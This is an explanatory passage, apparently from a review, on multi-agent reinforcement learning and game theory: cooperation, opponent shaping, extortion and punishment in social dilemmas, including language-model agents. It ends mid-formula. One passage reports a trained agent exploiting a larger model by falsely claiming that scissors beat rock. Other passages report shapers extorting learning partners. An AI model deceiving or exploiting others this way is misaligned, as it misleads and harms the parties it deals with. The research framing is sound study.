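Agents trained on individual reward earned less in every game, but the loss varied widely. It was fairly small in Coop Mining, where a miner earns 1 for iron and 8 for gold. Two to four miners must work on the same gold ore within three steps to extract it, but each of them gets the full 8, so miners have a selfish reason to help one another.

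In Clean Up, by contrast, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. If only one or two agents start cleaning by chance, they get no reward to learn from, which helps explain why the return was zero and not merely low.

In the game Coins, agents can do badly as a group even when they collect just as many coins. Each of the two players gains 1 for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other player loses 2. Agents trained on individual reward picked up about 101 coins of their own colours. Each wrongly coloured coin lowers the total return by 1, so their return of 39 implies that they also took about 62 of those. That makes about 163 coins, compared with 164 for agents trained on the common reward, so nearly all of the difference in return comes from whose coins they took.

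In Harvest, self-interested agents left only about one apple on the open map, compared with about 24 under the common reward. Walls hardly helped them, although agents could use a beam to defend the rooms. Perolat and colleagues' agents had used theirs to recover from the collapse, but the two studies differ in more than the algorithm. Apples in SocialJax regrow with a probability of at most 0.025 per step, a quarter of the highest rate in the 2017 experiment, so overharvesting is harder to undo. (Language models can fail at a similar task without any training in it: every team that Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested on a variant of Harvest eventually used up the apples.)

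### What the common reward does and doesn't show

The common reward is a useful comparison, but a group can do better. If every agent receives the same total, an agent can't easily tell which of its own actions helped, and it receives the reward even when it does nothing. In Clean Up, agents that kept part of their own reward and shared the rest earned 1,780, compared with 970 under the common reward. The table therefore understates how much reward the group loses to self-interest in that game.

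Xu and colleagues had even less success with a common objective. They trained seven agents to maximise total reward in SocialJax's Clean Up, and the group levelled off at about 40 apples per episode. Only two of the agents learned to harvest, which gave a Gini coefficient of nearly 0.8. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to giving each agent its own neural network, since agents that share one network in effect learn a single policy. But Guo and colleagues found almost identical learning curves with shared and separate networks. Xu and colleagues' agents may instead have needed more training, since they trained for only 300,000 steps, compared with 300 million for Guo and colleagues. Their episodes were also shorter, at 100 steps instead of 1,000.

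More recent experiments in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) confirm that self-interested PPO agents often fail to cooperate. In the five-agent version of a game called Escape Room, at least three agents must pull a lever in the same step to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent standing at the open door gains 10. The best possible total is 17, when three agents pull and two leave. Self-interested agents never learned to pull the lever, because doing so only ever rewards other agents, and they earned nothing. They also rarely cleaned in Clean Up.

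In Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues compared self-interested agents with agents whose training also took the others' rewards into account. The second group produced more apples, but nearly all of the extra ones went to a single agent, so the group scored lower than the self-interested agents on Nash welfare, here a geometric mean of the agents' returns. A control that ignored the other agents and only rescaled each agent's own reward had the highest Nash welfare. Some of the loss that studies attribute to self-interest in Harvest may therefore come from their training setup.

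Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained on the common reward with agents trained on individual reward. On the open Harvest map, a single self-interested agent severely reduced the others' returns by taking the last apple in patch after patch. When the apples were split between two rooms, it took more than one self-interested agent to do this, because a lone agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

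In six of the nine games, including Coins, Gift Refinement and all three versions of Harvest, an agent did better with the cooperative policy than with the selfish one if all the others cooperated. This suggests that cooperation might last in those games if agents could reach it, even though agents that start from scratch don't. But the test included only two kinds of policy, so an agent could still gain by defecting in a way that wasn't tested. In Coins, for example, an agent always gains 1 by taking a coin of the other player's colour, so a cooperator that also picked up any such coin in its path would probably do better still.

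## When is cooperation stable among self-interested agents, and does learning find it?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If the agents play repeatedly, each can base its next choice on what the other did before. The threat of losing future cooperation can then make it worthwhile to cooperate now, even for an agent that cares only about its own return.

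### How patient the agents must be

Garrido-Merchán works out the condition for the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects and defect forever after that. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If neither player ever defects, each earns 3 in every round, which with a discount factor of $\gamma$ adds up to

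$$3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}.$$

A player that defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Cooperating is at least as good if $3 \geq 5(1-\gamma) + \gamma$, which means

$$\gamma \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

Cooperating yields less than defecting at $\gamma = 0.4$ (5.0 versus 5.67) but more at $\gamma = 0.6$ (7.5 versus 6.5). The threat to defect in every round is also credible, because once both players do so, neither can gain by stopping alone.

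When punishment is milder, players must be more patient for cooperation to last. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move, so it punishes a single defection only once. Its partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. At $\gamma = 0.6$ this is worth 7.81, more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if $\gamma$ is at least 2/3.

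Both strategies work only in a game without a known last round. If the agents know that round 100 is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agents also need some memory. An agent whose policy ignores the past can't carry out either threat, and two such agents can sustain only mutual defection. Each agent must also see what the other did. If they get only a noisy signal, any rule that punishes defectors will sometimes punish a partner who cooperated.

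Researchers choose the discount factor and the agents' memory when they design an experiment. Garrido-Merchán points out that if agents defect at $\gamma = 0.4$ and cooperate at $\gamma = 0.6$, the experiment may have measured only the threshold of 0.5, not any property of the learning algorithm.

### Many other outcomes are stable too

The folk theorem generalises the argument. In the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986, it concerns the average payoffs that players can reach by mixing the outcomes of a game. Take any such combination that gives every player more than the others could hold it down to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces exactly those payoffs. (The theorem also assumes that everyone sees all past moves, that the players share a source of random numbers, and that their payoffs can vary independently.)

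In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so the theorem covers every reachable combination of average payoffs in which both players get more than 1. That includes mutual cooperation, but it also includes an arrangement in which the first player exploits the second in three rounds out of every five and both cooperate in the other two. If the second player ever refuses, both defect from then on. The second player averages 1.2 by accepting and would get 1 by refusing, so it does better to accept if it is patient enough.

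| Equilibrium for patient players | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **One exploits the other in three rounds of five** | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| **Both always defect** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, so we can infer almost nothing about how well agents did from the fact that they reached an equilibrium of this game. Their payoffs depend on which equilibrium they reached. The concept of equilibrium doesn't determine which one that will be, and this problem is known as equilibrium selection.

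### How hard is it to find the best equilibrium?

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, showed that finding the equilibrium with the highest total reward in a one-shot game is hard in general, even with two players in symmetric positions. A designer therefore can't count on computing that equilibrium and then steering the agents towards it. The proof shows how to turn any logical formula into such a game. If some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium in which each player gets 1, and no outcome has a higher total. If no choice does, the only equilibrium gives each player 0.

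A fast method for finding the best equilibrium could therefore also be used to decide whether any given formula can be satisfied. That problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) shows that finding the best equilibrium remains hard even when players need only come close to their best replies and the total need only come close to the best one.

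Repetition can make the problem easier, because threats can stabilise outcomes that are not equilibria of a single round. With two very patient players and a known payoff table, a computer can calculate how low each player can hold the other's payoff, then find the mix of outcomes with the highest total payoff that gives both players more than those minimums. Both steps are linear programs, which computers solve quickly. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote, 2012) uses threats in a similar way for two-player Markov games. Its algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, but it searches for the fairest efficient outcome, which may not have the highest total payoff.

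Equilibria are harder to compute in other kinds of repeated game. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, cite earlier work suggesting that finding even one approximate equilibrium of a repeated game is intractable. They show that the task becomes manageable if the players have limited computing power and standard encryption is secure. For players who move in turn, *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games* (2012) proves that computing the highest total payoff in any equilibrium is as hard as solving mean-payoff games, for which nobody knew a fast algorithm when the paper appeared.

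If players can leave and start again with a new partner, the threat to stop cooperating deters exploitation much less. Starting each new partnership with a low-reward trial period can help. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each new pair defects for two rounds before cooperating. A player that exploits its partner and leaves gains 2 now, but gets 1 instead of 3 in each of the next two rounds. This brings no net gain if $2\gamma + 2\gamma^2 \geq 2$, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ of about 0.62 or more. The trial period reduces every new pair's reward, so a designer would want to keep that loss as small as possible.

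*Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) proves that finding the best equilibrium of this kind in symmetric games is NP-hard, but gives a fast method for getting as close to it as desired. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) finds that the problem is still NP-hard when the players' positions differ. If the partners aim for the highest total payoff after the trial period, an algorithm can solve it in reasonable time as long as the payoffs are not very large numbers.

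### Why independent learners end up defecting

The two-player prisoner's dilemma poses none of these computational problems, since mutual cooperation obviously gives the highest total payoff. Independent learners still tend to miss mutual cooperation because of what they experience early in training.

Suppose an agent's partner cooperates with probability $p$ after the agent has cooperated and with probability $q$ after it has defected. If the agent defects once against a partner that is cooperating, it gains 2. In the next round the partner is less likely to cooperate by $p - q$, which costs an agent that has gone back to cooperating $3\gamma(p-q)$. Cooperation therefore withstands this temptation only if

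$$\gamma(p - q) \geq \frac{2}{3}.$$

For a tit-for-tat partner, $p - q$ is 1, which gives the threshold of 2/3 again. But agents that have just started to learn choose more or less at random, regardless of what happened before, so $p - q$ is close to 0. Against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless, defecting earns 3 per round on average and cooperating earns 1.5. Both agents learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. After that, an agent that tries cooperating earns 0 instead of 1, and its partner doesn't respond by cooperating.

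An independent learner also updates its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. But the partner is learning too, and each time the learner defects, it helps teach the partner to defect. The update doesn't account for the reward the learner later loses as a result.

### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

Opponent shaping puts the missing effect back. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with an algorithm called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An independent learner changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that most increases $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

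$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big),$$

which is its return after the partner has taken one learning step of size $\alpha$. Since that step depends on $\theta_1$, the agent gets credit for changing what its partner learns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), independently trained agents had kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents discovered tit-for-tat on their own.

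Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, note that LOLA assumes knowledge of the partner's learning rule, accounts only for the immediate effect on the partner's learning, and relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives. The computation it needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, so Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, consider it impractical for language models and use a later algorithm, Advantage Alignment, instead.

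Advantage Alignment needs only a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent's advantage $A_t$ measures how much better its prospects are after the actions taken at step $t$ than they were on average beforehand. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Advantage Alignment changes the parameters of agent 1 in proportion to

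$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k\right) \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi^1_t\right].$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi^1_t$ is the change in parameters that makes the action at step $t$ more likely, and the bracket determines how far to go in that direction, or in the opposite one. Inside the bracket:

- $A^1_t$ is agent 1's own advantage, which ordinary training uses alone.
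- $\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$ adds up agent 1's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent ones. It is positive if things have been going well for agent 1.
- $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage. It is positive if the current actions help agent 2.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. At $\beta = 0$ the update is ordinary training.

Suppose that defecting now has an advantage of 1 for agent 1 and −3 for agent 2, that $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and that only the previous round counts as history:

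| Agent 1's advantage in the previous round | Own term | Extra term | Sum | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+2** | 1 | −2.43 | −1.43 | Defecting becomes less likely |
| **−2** | 1 | +2.43 | 3.43 | Defecting becomes more likely |

Agent 1 thus learns to help its partner after good rounds and harm it after bad ones. This is reciprocity, provided its policy can depend on what happened earlier. The derivation assumes that agent 2 favours actions with a higher estimated long-run payoff. If actions that helped agent 1 are regularly followed by good results for agent 2, agent 2 comes to value them more.

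The sum measures how well agent 1 did but not why, so it is also positive when agent 1 has just exploited its partner, and the extra term then favours being kind to the victim. Piche and colleagues also found that if $\beta$ is too large, agents can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive.

### Training language models in three dilemmas

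Piche and colleagues trained language models in three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They renamed the choices A and B and left out the game's name, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read about it.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 apiece to each player, and both players know all the values. Each player claims a quantity of each kind, and if the claims exceed the supply, the players share the items in proportion to their claims. Their combined payoff is highest if each item goes to whoever values it more, but either player can gain by claiming everything.

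The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The players then divide ten coins, each worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before they claim coins. If both claim all ten, each gets five, which are worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims none, the other gets 100, and since the hands vary from round to round, each averages 50.

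Ordinary training on each agent's own reward led models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the greedy payoff of 1 and fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

Advantage Alignment, which the researchers applied to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, did much better. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents trained this way each averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games. The "cooperator" was a fixed strategy in Split No-Comm and a model trained on the sum of both players' rewards in Trust-and-Split.

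| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Two greedy agents** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| **Cooperator and greedy agent** | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment and greedy agent** | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator** | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

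Greedy agents exploited the cooperators heavily but gained only slightly more than the Advantage Alignment agents they played against. The Advantage Alignment agents also exploited the cooperators to some extent.

Refusing to cooperate with an opponent that always stays greedy protects the agent but lowers the pair's total. In Split No-Comm, a cooperator and a greedy agent together earned 210, while an Advantage Alignment agent and a greedy agent together earned 168.5. In Trust-and-Split, the totals were 68.1 and 56.2. Refusing to cooperate raises the total only if the opponent learns from it.

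Piche and colleagues tested this by training a new agent, on its own reward alone, against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent learned to cooperate. When they trained one the same way against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, it learned to exploit the larger model, in some conversations by claiming that scissors beat rock. (Merely prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.)

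The method is not yet reliable. In each splitting game, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which lowers the averages. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. All three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed output.

Earlier results with small neural networks are also in some doubt. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to compare Advantage Alignment with other shaping methods in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, but left it out because it failed their check against the originally published results.

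Training also requires the other agent's advantages, which means access to its rewards, although the finished agent acts without this information. A laboratory training both agents can easily supply it, but this is much harder for two rival firms that each train their own agent.

### Shaping can also be used to exploit

An agent that can influence what its partner learns may use that influence to take a larger share of the gains rather than to bring about mutual cooperation. Garrido-Merchán describes a 2012 result by William Press and Freeman Dyson showing that a player who remembers only the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed, unequal division of the gains, which is called extortion.

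One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the other, and 0 after both defected. Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 per round while the extortioner gets 3.73. Their total of 5.64 is close to the 6 of mutual cooperation, so the two outcomes would look almost the same in a study that reported only total reward.

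Garcia Segura and colleagues got even more lopsided results with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. When both copies learned independently in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each ended up with a payoff of 1.00 per round. The researchers then made one copy a shaper by letting it learn from five 20-round games at a time. Its partner still updated after each game, so the shaper could observe how the partner changed over the five games. The shaper reached a payoff of 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10.

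The pair's total reward roughly doubled, from 2.00 to 4.06, but the shaper's partner lost nine tenths of its own reward because the shaper exploited the way it learned. This outcome is not an equilibrium, since the partner could have secured at least 1.00 by always defecting.

The same method helped both agents in a repeated Stag Hunt, where their interests are closer and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. Without a shaper, 90% of pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, and agents earned an average of 1.30 each. With a shaper, both agents earned about 3.96.

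Lee and colleagues found that one learning rule can lead to exploitation or cooperation depending on the partner. They used a second layer of training to find a rule that updates an agent's policy from its own experience. Once that training is over, the agent has no access to its partner's policy or rewards. Against an independent learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperated in 16.4% of rounds by the end, while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. When they replayed the matches with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match on, the partner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The partner's cooperation therefore came from how the agent kept changing its policy.

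Two agents using the discovered rule cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. However, when the rule played against itself in the second layer of training, the designers rewarded each copy with the average of both copies' returns. Each copy therefore benefited directly from the other's success, which makes this weaker evidence that self-interest alone leads to cooperation.

### Cooperation from a varied set of opponents

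In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation by changing only whom the agents played against. They used no special shaping term and didn't give agents access to one another's rewards.

Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The agents' recurrent neural networks could use the whole history of the current game, but received no information about which kind of opponent they faced.

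Over ten random seeds, the agents learned to cooperate whether they were trained with advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm, or with a new algorithm in which agents predict how the game will continue and choose actions accordingly.

The researchers got mutual defection instead of cooperation when they trained agents only against another learner. They got the same result when they told agents at the start of each game whether the opponent was another learner or a fixed strategy, and which fixed strategy it was.

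Weis and colleagues explain this by a sequence of steps, which they reproduced separately:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out during a game what its opponent was doing and to switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Since the frozen agent adapted to whatever it met, the new agent could steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. It had learned extortion.
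3. They let two extortioners play each other and continue learning. Each one's attempts to steer the other made both more cooperative, within single games and over the course of training.

In the full experiment, every agent both adapts within a game, which makes it open to pressure, and learns over many games how to pressure others. An agent that knows its opponent from the start doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its opponent has nothing to influence. This would explain why identifying the opponents destroyed cooperation.

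The third step is the least reliable. With the standard algorithm, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection. The full experiment did not have this problem, perhaps because the fixed strategies kept giving the agents a reason to adapt.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) also found that knowing the opponent's identity can hinder cooperation, but gives a different reason. In its experiments, agents could choose their partners. A cooperative agent that knows who it is facing has to learn separately how to treat each partner to avoid exploitation, while a defector can benefit once it has learned to exploit one, so cooperation takes longer to learn. Agents relied less on an opponent's identity when they could see five or ten of its past actions instead of one.

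The two explanations concern different setups, so both may be right. Both sets of results suggest that knowing more about one another does not always help agents cooperate.

### From pairs to groups

Almost all of this evidence comes from games between two agents, and in most of these games each agent has only two choices. When Lee and colleagues tried their method in a version of the game Coins, the rule it discovered was practically the same as ordinary independent learning. They suspect that the form they had given the rule was too restrictive. They leave tests in Harvest and Clean Up to future work.

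Reciprocity works well between two agents because withdrawing cooperation hurts only the one that defected. In a larger group, it hurts everyone. Take the five-player public goods game from earlier, in which each player gets 3 if all contribute. Suppose all of them stop contributing forever once anyone free-rides. A free-rider gets 3.4 once and 1 in every later round, so contributing is stable if

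$$\gamma \geq \frac{3.4 - 3}{3.4 - 1} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

In theory, this makes cooperation easier to sustain than in the prisoner's dilemma. But using the punishment greatly reduces everyone's payoff. If the other four tolerate one free-rider, they get 2.4 each and the group's total is 13 per round, whereas if they carry out the threat, everyone gets 1 and the total is 5.

Mistakes also become more frequent as the group grows. If each agent defects by accident in 1% of rounds, a pair has at least one accident in about 2% of rounds, and a group of twenty in about 18%. If the group stops cooperating after any defection, cooperation would soon collapse. A more forgiving group would cooperate for longer, but a deliberate free-rider could defect more often without being punished.

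Advantage Alignment has a version for more than two agents, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out. It adds up the extra term over all the other agents:

$$A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^i_k\right) A^j_t .$$

The inner sum depends only on how well agent $i$ has done, so it is the same for every other agent $j$. If one free-rider has made things worse for agent $i$, the term favours actions that harm all the others, including those that contributed. In Clean Up, an agent that responds to a free-rider by leaving the river dirty also takes apples away from the other cleaners. A fine aimed only at the free-rider would avoid this, if some agent is willing to give up some of its own reward to impose it.

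## Will self-interested agents learn to pay for punishing free-riders?

A fine aimed at a free-rider leaves the other contributors unharmed, and it works if it takes away more than free-riding brings in. In the public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3, a player gains 0.4 by keeping its unit, however many others contribute. If $k$ other players each fine it $\delta$, contributing becomes the better choice when

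$$k\delta > 1 - \frac{r}{n} = 0.4 .$$

A lone punisher therefore needs a fine above 0.4, while four punishers need only a little over 0.1 each. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold of 0.1 for a group in which everyone punishes. The threshold doesn't depend on how much reward a punisher gives up to impose a fine, but that loss is the main reason agents may never learn to punish.

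### What the punisher gets back

Suppose that four players contribute, one doesn't, and a fine of 0.5 also costs the punisher 0.5 immediately. The punisher gets something back only if the free-rider starts to contribute, which adds one unit to the fund and pays the punisher 0.6 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of contribution is worth 0.54 to the punisher, barely more than the 0.5 it spent. If a single fine made the free-rider contribute permanently, it would be worth $0.6 \times 0.9/(1-0.9) = 5.4$.

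Even then, the other three contributors would each gain 5.4 as well, without paying anything. In this favourable case, one contributor's payoffs are:

| | Another player fines the free-rider | Nobody else does |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine the free-rider** | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| **Leave it to others** | 5.4 | 0 |

A contributor should punish only if it expects nobody else to. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which every agent prefers that others give up some payoff to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can exploit. They cite an earlier result that punishment may spread at first if the punisher gains more from it than it loses, but only to a modest share of the population. That fits the table, where one punisher is enough and a second would lose 0.5 and gain nothing.

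With smaller fines of 0.11 each, four fines total 0.44 and deter free-riding, but three total only 0.33 and don't. No contributor can then leave punishment to the others, because free-riding would again earn more than contributing. However, an agent that starts punishing before the others do gives up reward to impose a fine that doesn't deter free-riding, so the agents have to discover punishment together.

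Learning also makes punishment hard to establish, because free-riders learn to avoid fines only if fines regularly follow free-riding, and other agents learn to impose fines only if free-riders respond to them. Neither condition holds at the start of training. A single fine also changes the free-rider's policy very little, and a punisher that learns independently treats that policy as fixed, so it gets no credit for the change.

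If punishment stops free-riding, agents no longer get practice at punishing. When everyone contributes, an agent that would punish free-riders gets the same reward as one that wouldn't, so nothing in its experience reinforces its willingness to punish.

### Punishing those who don't punish

An obvious remedy is to punish agents that let free-riders off. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tried this in 1986 with 20 simulated players, and called the rule a metanorm. When a player defected, it gained 3 points and each of the others lost 1. A player who saw a defection could punish it, in which case the punisher lost 2 points and the defector lost 9. Each player had a tendency to defect and a tendency to punish, and more successful players left more copies of themselves.

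Axelrod concluded that without the metanorm, punishment would mostly die out and defection would take over. Punishers lost 2 points each time they punished a defector, and gained back only 1 if the punishment prevented a later defection. Under the metanorm, players also punished anyone they saw ignoring a defection. As with punishing defectors, the punisher lost 2 points and the punished player lost 9. Axelrod found that the metanorm could prevent defection if the population started out favourably enough.

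Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it with far more computing power than he had. They confirmed that punishment collapses without the metanorm. But with Axelrod's settings, the metanorm also usually failed to prevent defection in the long run, and the starting conditions made no lasting difference.

The model also leaves out the problem that punishing a non-punisher lowers the punisher's own payoff too. Players would therefore prefer to leave it to others, which calls for punishing those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. Axelrod avoided this regress by giving each player a single tendency to punish that applied to both defectors and non-punishers, so no player could punish defectors but spare non-punishers.

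### An experiment with two bounties

A punisher might also benefit from its reputation, if others prefer it as a partner. *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether this benefit is enough to get learning agents to punish free-riders.

Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment twenty times. At the start of an episode, each agent either chose a partner or got one at random. Under direct punishment, the two partners decided after each round whether to punish each other. Under third-party punishment, two agents drawn at random from outside the pair each decided whether to punish one of the players. Some populations used both types of punishment. The researchers ran all three arrangements with and without partner choice, which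 made six set-ups.

Every agent had a public reputation score. It rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. Agents could not refuse a partner, so those chosen more often played more games. Each agent used separate deep Q-networks for playing, for punishing and, where it had the choice, for selecting a partner.

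Punishing cost the punisher 10 and the target 3. If the target had defected, the environment also paid the punisher a bounty, and the researchers compared two sizes:

| | Bounty of 7 | Bounty of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher's net result, target defected** | −3 | +2 |
| **Punisher's net result, target cooperated** | −10 | −10 |
| **Set-ups in which agents learned to cooperate** | None of six | All six |

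With the smaller bounty, no population learned to punish, even when punishers gained reputation and agents could choose partners by it. A better reputation helps an agent only by bringing it more games, and when everyone defects, those games are against defectors. The punishment network also received only the latest moves of the two players being judged, not their identities, so an agent could not tell whether a defector it had punished before had changed its behaviour.

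With the larger bounty, an agent needed no such reasons, because it immediately earned 2 for each correct punishment. An agent that loses nothing by punishing has no reason to leave it to others. The experiment therefore shows that a large enough reward removes the second-order problem, and that reputation did not make up for a loss of 3. It doesn't show whether reputation could make up for a smaller loss, because the researchers tested no values between −3 and +2.

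### The most cooperation and the least reward

Dasgupta and Musolesi used the bounty of 12 for all their other comparisons. Populations with both direct and third-party punishment learned to cooperate fastest and ended with the highest rate of cooperation, but they had the lowest total reward. Populations with only direct punishment had the highest total reward, especially when agents chose their partners, although about a tenth of agents were still defecting at the end.

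The difference came from misdirected punishment. Under direct punishment, agents punished many cooperators early on, and defection stayed high until around episode 350. But having so many defectors gave agents plenty of chances to learn which punishments benefited them, and they ended up punishing only defectors.

Under third-party punishment, cooperation rose much sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that agents therefore met too few defectors to learn to distinguish them reliably from cooperators. They continued to punish some cooperators, and each such punishment reduced the group's total payoff by 13. Agents in populations with both forms of punishment had twice as many chances to make this mistake.

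One setting complicates the explanation. Even at the end of training, the punishment network made a fifth of its choices at random, and half of those random choices would be to punish. That alone would lead agents to punish about one cooperator in ten, so some of the misdirected punishment may come from the exploration setting and not from poor learning. (The same setting applied to direct punishment, where agents reportedly stopped punishing cooperators altogether. This is puzzling unless the counts leave out random choices.)

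Defection spread when the punishment network's inputs included reputations as well as the latest moves, whether agents used direct or third-party punishment. Population size had much less effect, with groups of up to 30 agents behaving much like groups of five.

### Who pays the bounty?

The total reward in these comparisons includes the bounties, although they aren't taken from any agent's reward. Punishing a defector lowers the punisher's reward by 10 and the defector's by 3, but the bounty adds 12, so the total falls by only 1. Punishing a cooperator brings no bounty, so the total falls by 13.

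Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the bounty to the historical practice of letting punishers take an offender's property. But the defector loses only 3 while the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 must come from elsewhere. If the agents had to fund the bounties themselves, for example through a tax, each punished defector would lower the group's total by 13 instead of 1. Otherwise an outside sponsor would have to provide the 12, as the institution does in Han and colleagues' model.

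This correction would probably not change the ranking at the end of training. If every punishment causes a loss of 13, the total loss depends only on the number of punishments, and direct punishment alone produced the fewest. The correction would be much larger earlier in training, when agents under direct punishment had just learned that punishing defectors was profitable and there were still many defectors to punish. Total reward in that period leaves out nearly all of the loss from punishment. Any comparison with a group that never punishes would need the same correction.

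A profitable bounty also has a side effect: punishers earn less as defectors become rarer. Under direct punishment, agents punished less and less as cooperation spread, and defection never quite disappeared. In populations without choice of partner, small waves of free-riding and punishment continued after episode 750. (The foraging experiments that inspired the larger bounty also pay agents for punishing rule-breakers.)

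### Punishment by a fixed rule

Tang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that agents benefit from punishing others. Their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), gives no reward for punishing. Each agent has a detector for defection and a formula that sets a fine based on what it detects.

The detector is a neural network that learns which of another agent's actions would hurt the detector's owner most. Given what the owner observes and what everyone else does, it assigns a probability $\sigma(a)$ to each action $a$ of the agent it is judging. Training maximises

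$$\mathbb{E}\left[-r_i + \beta H(\sigma)\right],$$

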